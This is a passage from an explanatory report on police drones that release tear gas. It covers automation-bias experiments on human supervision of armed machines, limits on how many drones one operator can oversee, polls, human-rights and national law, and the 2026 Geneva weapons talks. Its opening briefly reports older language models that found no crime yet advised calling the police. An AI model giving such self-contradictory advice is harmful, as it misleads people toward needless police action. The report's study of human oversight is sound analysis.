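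Some of these recommendations may have been reasonable, since a resident can have good grounds to call the police before a crime. Jain and colleagues did not ask people the same question for comparison, and their prompt described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which invites suspicion. The clearest problem is inconsistency, because a model that reports no crime and then recommends calling the police has given no usable reason for its advice.

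These three models are long out of date. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of such errors, still uses the GPT-4 answers as its example. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a police force would need to test that on the kind of footage it uses before relying on their advice.

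## Experiments and surveys on human supervision of armed machines

Police could guard against a detector's false alarms by having an officer approve each release of gas, or by giving the officer a few seconds to stop it. Either arrangement helps only if the officer notices the detector's mistakes. In experiments with simulated targets, people often changed their minds because a machine's advice contradicted their own judgement. Military cadets followed wrong advice less often than other young adults, but none of the experiments tested police officers.

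### A robot that answered at random

For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 558 people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each round, the player saw eight black-and-white pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and the player had to say which symbol had been on it and how confident they were.

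A robot then agreed or disagreed. It had told players that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs, but not that its answers would be random. It contradicted them in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. The researchers had reminded players that mistakes could kill children. After the robot responded, players answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

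| | University participants | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Players almost always kept their first answer when the robot agreed, but when it disagreed, the online volunteers' final answers were right less than half the time. The robot answered at random, so when it contradicts someone who is right 65 per cent of the time, it is wrong 65 per cent of the time. It disagreed in only half of the rounds, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much as in those rounds, roughly 9 percentage points for the university group and 12 for the volunteers.

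When deciding whether to fire after a disagreement, players also went against their first identification in 62 per cent of rounds in the university experiment and 67 per cent online. Some fired on people they had first called civilians, and others spared people they had called enemies. They gave up a "civilian" answer less readily than an "enemy" one, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

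The robot's appearance made little difference. Online volunteers reversed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A text alert on a police officer's screen might therefore be nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, which is a little harsh on the players. They were unsure of a difficult memory task and had no direct way to find out that the robot was useless. The one clue was that it contradicted them in half of the rounds, whereas a robot that was always right would have done so in only about a third. Few people would work that out during 12 rounds. A police officer could be in a similar position, because nobody may ever establish whether the man the software picked out had thrown anything.

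### Experience with AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite one's own better judgement or other evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined how people's reliance on a machine varies with their experience of AI. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

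Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer in 20 per cent of the rounds in which the algorithm gave advice. The rate was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

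The curve shows how much people relied on the algorithm, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer was right when the advice was correct. Its upper end is uncertain, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The rates look much lower than those in the missile experiment partly because they include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Counting only disagreements would roughly double them, to between 32 and 50 per cent.

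### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the algorithm was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

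The cadets' training may explain part of why they did better than the civilians, but this comparison cannot show how much. West Point selects its students as well as teaching them about AI and military decisions, and the cadets were already better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken part in 2022, before chatbots became common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small course bonus.

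People can also reject a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification. Overreliance has also killed people. Horowitz and Kahn describe how Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents in 2003 after the automated system misidentified aircraft. The organisation operating the missiles usually left the system on its automatic settings.

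Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians each failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates the problem. The number of rounds in their analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, so the count seems to include rounds in which correct advice confirmed the person's answer and they had nothing to change.

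### Would police and soldiers behave the same way?

The cadets are closer to soldiers than other students or online volunteers are, but they were still students answering a survey. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their game does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. An officer watching a protest could replay the video, call a colleague or recognise the street, but might also be tired, frightened or under orders to clear the square. These differences could make the officer better or worse at catching errors than the people in the experiments.

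Long experience with an accurate machine may not help people catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If police software has been right every day for months, its operator has less reason to check for mistakes.

People seem warier of a machine's moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a person. Participants often doubted that the robot understood morality, and none described following it blindly, though people might not admit to doing so or even notice it. But an officer could reject a machine's advice on whether gas is justified and still accept its identification of a particular man as the stone-thrower. The machine would then have a large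 influence on any decision that depends on who threw the stone.

The missile and aircraft experiments tested how people respond to advice before making an active choice, which resembles having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the machine uses force if the supervisor does nothing. Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A supervisor who fails to stop a release of gas may therefore feel less responsible than one who orders it. Their own experiment could not test this, because participants always received advice before they could change an answer.

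### How many drones can one person supervise?

A supervisor also has to be looking at the right screen. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use their title's term for the number of robots one person can operate. It depends on how long each check takes and how long a robot can work without attention, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call neglect time. For drones, the usual formula is:

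drones per operator = (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 45 seconds and each check takes 15 seconds, one operator can supervise four drones (45 ÷ 15 + 1 = 4), because the operator has time to check three others before returning to the first. Skydio's sales demonstration also had four drones per operator, with two operators and eight drones.

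If a riot lengthens each check to 45 seconds, the number of drones one operator can handle falls to 45 ÷ 45 + 1 = 2. A riot would probably also shorten the time a drone can safely go unwatched. If that time fell to 15 seconds, the result would be 15 ÷ 45 + 1 ≈ 1.3, so each operator could handle only one drone.

With the same numbers, an operator's veto can be weak. Suppose four drones each give a ten-second warning before releasing gas, and the operator checks them in turn for 15 seconds each, returning to each drone once a minute. A drone's warning overlaps with a check of that drone only if it starts within a certain 25 seconds of each minute, so the operator would miss about 58 per cent of warnings completely. A loud alarm would bring the operator over sooner but interrupt the check of another drone. If a detector raised 267 alarms over one crowd, as in the earlier example, an operator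 who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than an hour.

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula assumes the operator moves smoothly from one robot to the next and never responds to a false alarm. But people need time to remember what was happening on each screen, and two drones may need attention at once. The formula also does not measure whether the operator makes the right decision in the time available.

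Researchers disagree about whether the fan-out formula gives too high or too low a number. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested people and found that the two most common versions predicted too many robots. They explain that operators act on their own estimate of how long a robot can operate unattended, which may be wrong. But *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematical analysis and simulations of robots surveying an area, and its maximum team sizes were always equal to or larger than the fan-out figure. For armed drones, the result from real people is the safer guide, because a drone could gas the wrong people before a late check.

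### Which remedies help?

Participants in both the missile and aircraft experiments had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, but the missile players still reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. The researchers had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped somewhat. Players who kept their answers after a disagreement had rated their initial confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who changed them. Asking for a person's own judgement first may therefore work best when the picture is clear enough for them to be sure.

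**Warnings and explanations.** People followed the robot despite its warning that it could make mistakes. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Among the comparable civilians, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people check the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For a gas drone, this suggests showing the officer the video from before the alarm, not just the label "throwing" and a percentage.

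**Training.** In the nine-country experiment, people who did better in the practice rounds, where they received feedback, were slightly less likely to change their answers later. This could reflect natural ability as much as practice. The cadets' results are encouraging, but participants were not randomly assigned to West Point or an ordinary university. A proper test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of police officers to spot the software's errors, then show the whole group the same videos.

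An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals reduced overtrust with "cognitive forcing", methods that make people think before they agree with a machine. Holbrook and colleagues cite this experiment and suggest two such methods for life-or-death decisions: requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, and giving advice only on request. They did not test either method in the missile game.

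A delay also takes up the operator's attention. Adding ten seconds to a 15-second check would reduce the fan-out from 4 to 2.8 (45 ÷ 25 + 1), so one operator could supervise two drones instead of four. If police want officers to think carefully about each use of force, they will need either more officers or fewer drones.

### What people say about autonomous weapons

Most Americans tell pollsters that a person should make the final decision to kill, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Fox News reported a poll of voters taken around the fifth week of the 2026 war with Iran. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, published a poll of 1,976 adults in February. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI safeguards, published a poll with 2,200 responses in March.

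| Source | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Who should have the final say on a strike that could kill people? | A human 93%, AI systems alone 7% |
| ITIF | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | Yes 79% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should US military policy require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target? | Definitely 53%, probably 20%, no 12%, not sure 15% |

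The two answers in the Fox News poll add up to 100 per cent, so respondents apparently had to choose one or the other. Allowing people to say "probably" or "not sure" makes support look less firm. Vaguer wording can also attract agreement. Rocco reports in the campaign group's press release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, that 75 per cent wanted lethal decisions to involve "meaningful human judgment". Those who agreed may have had quite different ideas of what "meaningful" requires.

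Many respondents may also misunderstand the term "autonomous weapons". About four in ten voters in the Fox News poll were comfortable with the military using them, but only 7 per cent of all voters would leave the final decision to AI alone. Most of those comfortable with the weapons must therefore have wanted a human to make that decision. They may have been imagining a weapon that flies itself but fires only with human approval.

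Opinion is more divided on building such weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49 per cent supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 per cent favoured deployment. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 per cent of respondents to a 2025 Gallup poll opposed developing AI weapons for use in war, and 39 per cent were in favour. Opinion shifted towards development when respondents considered that another country might be developing them.

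*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence from outside the United States. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses included analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, jamming communications with drones, and suggesting targets or attacks.

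The least popular use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Calling it a defence system probably raised its ratings, and the researchers expect that an attacking weapon would have met more opposition from people who object to such machines on principle.

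People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to approve of its military uses. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower ratings for the fully autonomous weapon but was almost unrelated to ratings of the six uses as a whole. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear what other countries will do with it.

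### How the scenario changes the answer

Researchers have argued for a decade about which of these answers represents people's real opinion. Horowitz published an experiment in which support for autonomous weapons varied with the scenario. The political scientist Charli Carpenter (2016) then objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* that his questions led people to think about usefulness and set morality aside, and that he had measured when people will depart from their moral concerns for practical reasons. Horowitz (2016) defended his approach in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, while praising her earlier survey as "path-breaking".

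Her objection is a good reason not to treat responses to a single scenario as the public's overall view. But a question without a scenario is not neutral either, because respondents imagine their own, perhaps from a film. Governments also make these decisions in particular circumstances, so it is useful to know which circumstances change people's minds.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a more recent experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Respondents in China were more supportive overall.

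Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends partly on their reasons for holding them. People who mainly worry about mistakes might change their minds if the machine becomes more accurate, while people who think no machine should ever decide to kill have little reason to do so.

None of these questions mentions tear gas. People may object less to a machine that uses it on a crowd than to one that kills, or they may object more to any machine that uses force on their fellow citizens.

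### Police drones and armed robots

In polls, support for police drones varies widely with their purpose. A University of Nevada, Las Vegas survey of American adults (UNLV 2014) found that 93 per cent supported drones for search and rescue but only 43 per cent supported them for monitoring crowds at large public events. Drones have become much more familiar since then, and "large public events" could mean football matches or protests.

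A National Policing Institute survey about number-plate cameras, not drones, found that 88.3 per cent of respondents accepted the cameras for finding missing or abducted children and 17.7 per cent for monitoring protests. Publicity campaigns hardly changed opinions, but independent audits, recorded reasons for each search and public reports increased support.

In San Francisco, 68 per cent of 662 likely voters supported police drones for monitoring areas with heavy drug use, according to Police1. GrowSF, the advocacy group that ran the poll, chose a purpose that many residents might favour. The result is therefore weak evidence of public opinion on drones over demonstrations, the subject of the dispute over the city's draft police policy.

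Polls on armed police robots are harder to find, and the closest evidence is political. In December 2022, San Francisco's supervisors halted a policy that would have let police use robots for deadly force, only days after approving it, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). Protesters had gathered outside City Hall the day before the vote. They may have influenced the supervisors, but their protest doesn't show what most residents thought.

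## Legal rules on force used through drones

San Francisco's supervisors debated robots that could kill. Most specific bans on armed police machines also cover only lethal force, which leaves out tear gas. General rules on police force cover tear gas whether an officer throws the grenade or releases it from a drone.

### Four tests for dropping gas on a crowd

In 1990, a United Nations congress on crime in Havana adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. The UN human rights office added its Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement in 2020, with advice on specific weapons such as tear gas, water cannon and plastic bullets. Both documents explain how police can respect rights under treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but neither is itself a treaty. India, Israel, Albania and the United States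 have joined the Covenant. Force has to be legal, necessary and proportionate, and police have to take precautions to make force less likely or less harmful.

Suppose 20 people in one corner of a crowd of 5,000 are throwing stones at a police line, and an officer is considering dropping a gas grenade on them from a drone.

Legality means that national law must allow the force and the force must serve a lawful purpose. Stopping people from throwing stones is a lawful purpose, but ending a march because the government dislikes its message is not. The law should also be clear enough for people to know which weapons police may use and when. A court may accept an old power to "disperse a riot" as sufficient, but that power doesn't specify how high a drone should fly, how much wind is too much or how far the drone should stay from a hospital.

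In 2006 a police officer in Diyarbakır fired a tear gas grenade that hit a 13-year-old boy in the face. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Abdullah Yaşa and Others v. Turkey* (2013) that this violated the ban on inhuman treatment. It also criticised Turkey for having had no specific rules on tear gas grenades at the time.

Force is necessary only if milder means have failed or have no real chance of working. Officers could warn stone-throwers, pull the police line back out of range or send a team to arrest them. A drone's camera can reduce the need for gas by following a stone-thrower to a side street where officers can arrest him. Necessity also limits the amount and duration of force, and this limit is hard to meet with gas because it lingers. If the stone-throwers run away while the grenade is falling, most of the people who breathe the gas will have thrown nothing.

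A necessary measure can still be disproportionate if it does too much harm for what it achieves. If the cloud covers a circle 20 metres across and two people are standing on each square metre, the gas would reach about 630 people. Even if all 20 throwers were among them, 97% of the people gassed would be peaceful. That would be hard to justify if the stones were only breaking shop windows. If the 20 were beating an officer to death, police could have good reason to gas the bystanders too, especially if the alternative was to open fire.

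Precaution begins long before a protest. The Basic Principles tell governments to evaluate "non-lethal" weapons carefully to minimise the risk to uninvolved people. For a gas drone, this would mean dropping canisters over an empty field and measuring where they land, which the Chandigarh police have not reported doing. On the day of the protest, officers need to check the wind and the exits and have medical help ready. The 2020 Guidance also advises police not to fire irritant projectiles directly at people, mainly because of the risk of head injuries. This advice was probably written with launchers in mind, but a canister falling from 30 metres is also likely to hit people on the head.

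Whether the use of gas in Chandigarh passes these tests depends on the order of events. If marchers were attacking officers with swords when the gas fell, the police have a good argument that they needed it, but stones thrown only after the gas fell cannot justify it. The announcements made by drone count in the police's favour if they gave people a clear warning and enough time to leave, but the published accounts do not show whether they did.

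### General Comment 37 and weapons without an operator

In General Comment 37 (2020), the Human Rights Committee, the 18 independent experts who monitor the Covenant, explained how these rules apply to protests. It says police may disperse an assembly only in exceptional cases, when the assembly as a whole is no longer peaceful or when there is clear evidence of an imminent threat of serious violence that measures such as targeted arrests could not deal with. Police should direct force at violent people as far as possible. The committee treats tear gas as a last resort because it tends to affect people indiscriminately. Police should first warn the crowd and give people time to leave, and they should never use the gas in confined spaces, so dropping it into the walled compound at al-Aqsa is questionable.

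The comment also covers remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. The committee urges caution with remotely controlled weapons because they may escalate tensions, but it does not ban them. The police may therefore use a remotely piloted drone to release gas if they meet all the other conditions.

The committee bans fully autonomous weapons at assemblies if they can use lethal force "without meaningful human intervention once a system has been deployed". An officer who only switches the weapon on in the morning would not provide such intervention. It is less clear whether a supervisor with ten seconds to stop each shot would, because the committee does not define "meaningful".

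The literal wording of the ban does not cover a drone that can release only tear gas. The committee probably did not mean to include gas, since it discusses tear gas separately as a less-lethal weapon. A lawyer could still argue that such a drone can use lethal force, because gas and falling canisters sometimes kill. Even if the ban does not apply, an autonomous gas drone would have to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. Its system would have to check that officers could not arrest the thrower, that the people around him had heard a warning and that they had somewhere to go. No detector described so far checks any of these things, so police would find it very hard to use such a drone lawfully even without an express ban.

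A general comment is the committee's interpretation of the Covenant and does not bind states as the Covenant does. Courts often give these comments weight, but governments can disagree with them. Of the four countries, only Albania lets individuals complain to the committee, so someone tear-gassed in Chandigarh or the Negev would have to rely on national courts.

### National laws on armed police drones

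North Dakota's 2015 law on police drones is the best-known example of a ban that covers only lethal weapons. Representative Rick Becker's original bill would have prohibited all weapons on police drones, but legislators narrowed the ban after police representatives objected. Some news reports then said that the state had legalised drones with Tasers and tear gas. This was misleading because the law leaves these weapons out of the ban without authorising them, and the ordinary limits on police force still apply.

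Illinois took the opposite approach in 2023, when it passed a law forbidding police to put any weapon on a drone, lethal or not. The ban expressly covers chemical irritants. The same law gave police more freedom to watch parades and festivals with drones, after a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park the year before.

Federal aviation law is less clear about gas. Under section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, nobody may fly a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission, and each violation can cost up to $25,000. A dangerous weapon is one that is used to cause, or is readily capable of causing, death or serious bodily injury. A gun plainly qualifies. A tear gas grenade might qualify because of the gas, the heat or the weight of the canister, but a police department could argue that none of these normally causes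 serious injury. The agency can also grant permission, although its job is to keep aircraft safe and it may not be well placed to judge whether using gas on a crowd is justified.

American police must also respect the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court told judges to assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. A drone operator may be a kilometre away and see the scene only on a screen. Courts could hold this limited view against the operator, or expect more care because the operator was out of range of thrown stones.

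India, Israel and Albania do not appear to have published laws specifically on gas from police drones. India's code of criminal procedure, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, which took effect in 2024, allows a magistrate or certain police officers to order five or more people to disperse if they are likely to disturb the peace. If the group refuses, police may use force. This is a much lower threshold than the imminent threat of serious violence in General Comment 37. The code also bars prosecution of officers who disperse a crowd in good faith, unless the government approves it. India's Drone Rules of 2021 deal mainly with registration, safety and airspace.

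Drones can also cause disputes over state borders that hand-thrown grenades rarely would. When Haryana's police flew gas drones at Shambhu, officials in neighbouring Punjab objected that the aircraft had crossed into their territory.

Israeli police rely on general powers and internal procedures, and the army has its own orders in the occupied West Bank. Albania has laws on assemblies and on the state police. As a member of the Council of Europe, it must also follow the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Turkish case is directly relevant. Koha Jonë asked which rules governed the drone in Tirana. If there were none, a European court could count that against Albania even before considering where the gas fell.

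| Place | Main rule | Tear gas from a police drone |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | Ban on lethal weapons on police drones | Outside the ban |
| Illinois | Ban on all weapons on police drones | Prohibited |
| United States, aviation law | Permission needed for a "dangerous weapon" | Unclear |
| India | General power to disperse assemblies | No specific published rule apparent; police use it |
| Israel | General police powers and internal or military orders | No specific published rule apparent; police and army use it |
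| Albania | Laws on assemblies and police; European Convention on Human Rights | No specific published rule apparent; police very probably used it |

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates some of the software a police drone might use, but not the decision to use force. It applies to ordinary policing but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It generally prohibits police from using facial recognition on live video of public places, with exceptions such as finding an abducted person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

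The Act also classes some systems as "high-risk", including software that recognises emotions or assesses the risk that someone will commit a crime. Their makers must test and document them, and design them so that a person can oversee them and ignore or stop them. The Act expressly mentions automation bias as something to guard against. These duties are being phased in.

A regulator or court would have to decide which of the Act's categories, if any, covers a violence detector. Software that labels a raised arm "throwing" doesn't identify anybody, and the Act's preamble distinguishes detecting an obvious gesture from recognising an emotion. But depending on its design, a detector might count as profiling suspects or assessing the risk of a crime.

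Even if the detector were high-risk, the Act would not clearly require an officer to approve each release of gas. It may be enough that someone can stop the machine, which is closer to a human on the loop than in it. The Act normally requires two people to confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. It has no similar check for releasing gas. The Act does not cover a manually operated drone with no AI software, and it does not bind the police of Albania, which is outside the EU.

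### When the law of war applies

It can be unclear whether police rules or the law of war should govern a crowd. In 2018 human rights groups asked Israel's Supreme Court to restrict live fire at the Gaza border protests. The government argued that the protests were part of its armed conflict with Hamas, and the court dismissed the petitions. The UN Commission of Inquiry, however, regarded the demonstrations as civilian and judged the shootings mainly by the rules for policing. The court case was about live fire, but the same disagreement affects how to judge a drone dropping gas on the same crowd.

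In war, the rule of distinction protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects soldiers who surrender. According to the Red Cross, as reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, recognising a surrender may depend on understanding a gesture in context. Violence detectors are also weak at interpreting gestures in context.

"Proportionality" means something different in war than in policing. A commander must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count, whereas police must also consider harm to the person they use force against. An army may therefore bomb enemy soldiers asleep in a barracks, while police may not use gas on a sleeping rioter for what he did earlier that day.

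Precaution in war means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. A pilot with a working video link can call off an attack until shortly before impact, but an autonomous weapon can do so only if its designers gave it a way to recognise that the target is protected and programmed it to stop.

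### The Pentagon's approval process

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 turns some of these duties into a procedure. Besides its flexible standard of human judgement, it requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Designers must also reduce the chance that a failure causes an unintended attack.

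Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. At each stage, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence must agree. The directive exempts some defensive systems supervised by an operator, such as those that protect a crewed ship or staffed base against sudden attacks. It also exempts weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

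That last exemption does not cover people, so a military drone that chose and gassed people in a crowd by itself would need senior approval. This makes the directive broader than General Comment 37's ban in one respect, but weaker because officials can approve such a weapon, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

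### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty would be harder for one government to rewrite. States had a chance to start negotiating one at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol, an addition to the convention that binds the states that accept it. According to Al Bayan, their protocol would ban certain autonomous weapons, restrict others and keep people responsible for the use of force.

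In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that about a dozen states supported that deadline and a clear majority supported 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

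Russia objected to the agenda and asked to confine statements by the European Union and other observers to a single session at the end of the week, Al Bayan reports. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the opening session soon after it started. The procedural disputes also prevented states from reviewing how they were applying the existing convention, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

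More than 95 countries support binding rules, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Anews. A Swiss news report reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the number at nearly 100. But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, according to a Reuters report cited by Al Bayan. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany to the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But the same article also says that European countries and NATO members, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Some governments may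 have been willing to accept a protocol without pushing for one. Otherwise, the article misreports some of their positions.

Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the American delegation had looked for a text everyone could accept. Løvold blames both countries. The two accounts are compatible, since a delegation can look for consensus and still insist on a weak text. Løvold gives the most detailed history of the wording:

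| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets, with weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
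| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Most of this happened in private, and Løvold reports some of it second-hand, including the Russian delegation's claim that it had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Thöni partly supports the account. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes him as saying that some delegations, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate".

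Thöni announced the agreement, which the Swiss foreign ministry says Peru helped to broker. A group of government experts now has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument by consensus. Anews reports that in 2028 the experts are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The agreement does not commit states to ban any weapon.

### How much did the mandate change?

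The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters because "negotiate" would have suggested that states were making a treaty. Governments can elaborate a political declaration, a guide to good practice or a protocol. Russia and the United States can therefore take part for two years without accepting that the result will bind them.

The new mandate still goes further than the old one. According to a United Nations document, the experts were previously to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Now they are to write the instrument itself. Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Both descriptions are partly fair, because the text has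 advanced without a stronger legal commitment.

The experts could still lose provisions they have drafted. In March 2026, their draft included "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that select and attack targets, ThePrint reported. In September, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. That requirement would have come close to requiring a human in the loop. "Context appropriate" control leaves each government more room to decide that a supervisor, or a setting made in advance, is enough.

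The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects. For other autonomous weapons, Al Bayan reports that the ICRC proposes limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, as well as an effective way to switch the weapon off.

States that want to move faster have other options. In October 2026, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument. An earlier assembly resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had asked for the experts' elements to be finished "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) notes that Article 8 of the convention also allows a majority of members to convene a conference to negotiate a protocol.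 Governments have previously agreed treaties outside the convention, banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and one on autonomous weapons might likewise lack the countries best able to build them.

### Why a tear gas drone at a protest may stay outside the treaty

A protocol would probably not cover protests because the convention is about armed conflict. When members extended it to civil wars in 2001, they excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". They also allowed later protocols to have a different scope, so negotiators could agree to include policing. That is unlikely under the new mandate because, according to Anews, the instrument is to address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC, which wants strong rules, also describes the experts' draft as protecting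 "people affected by armed conflict".

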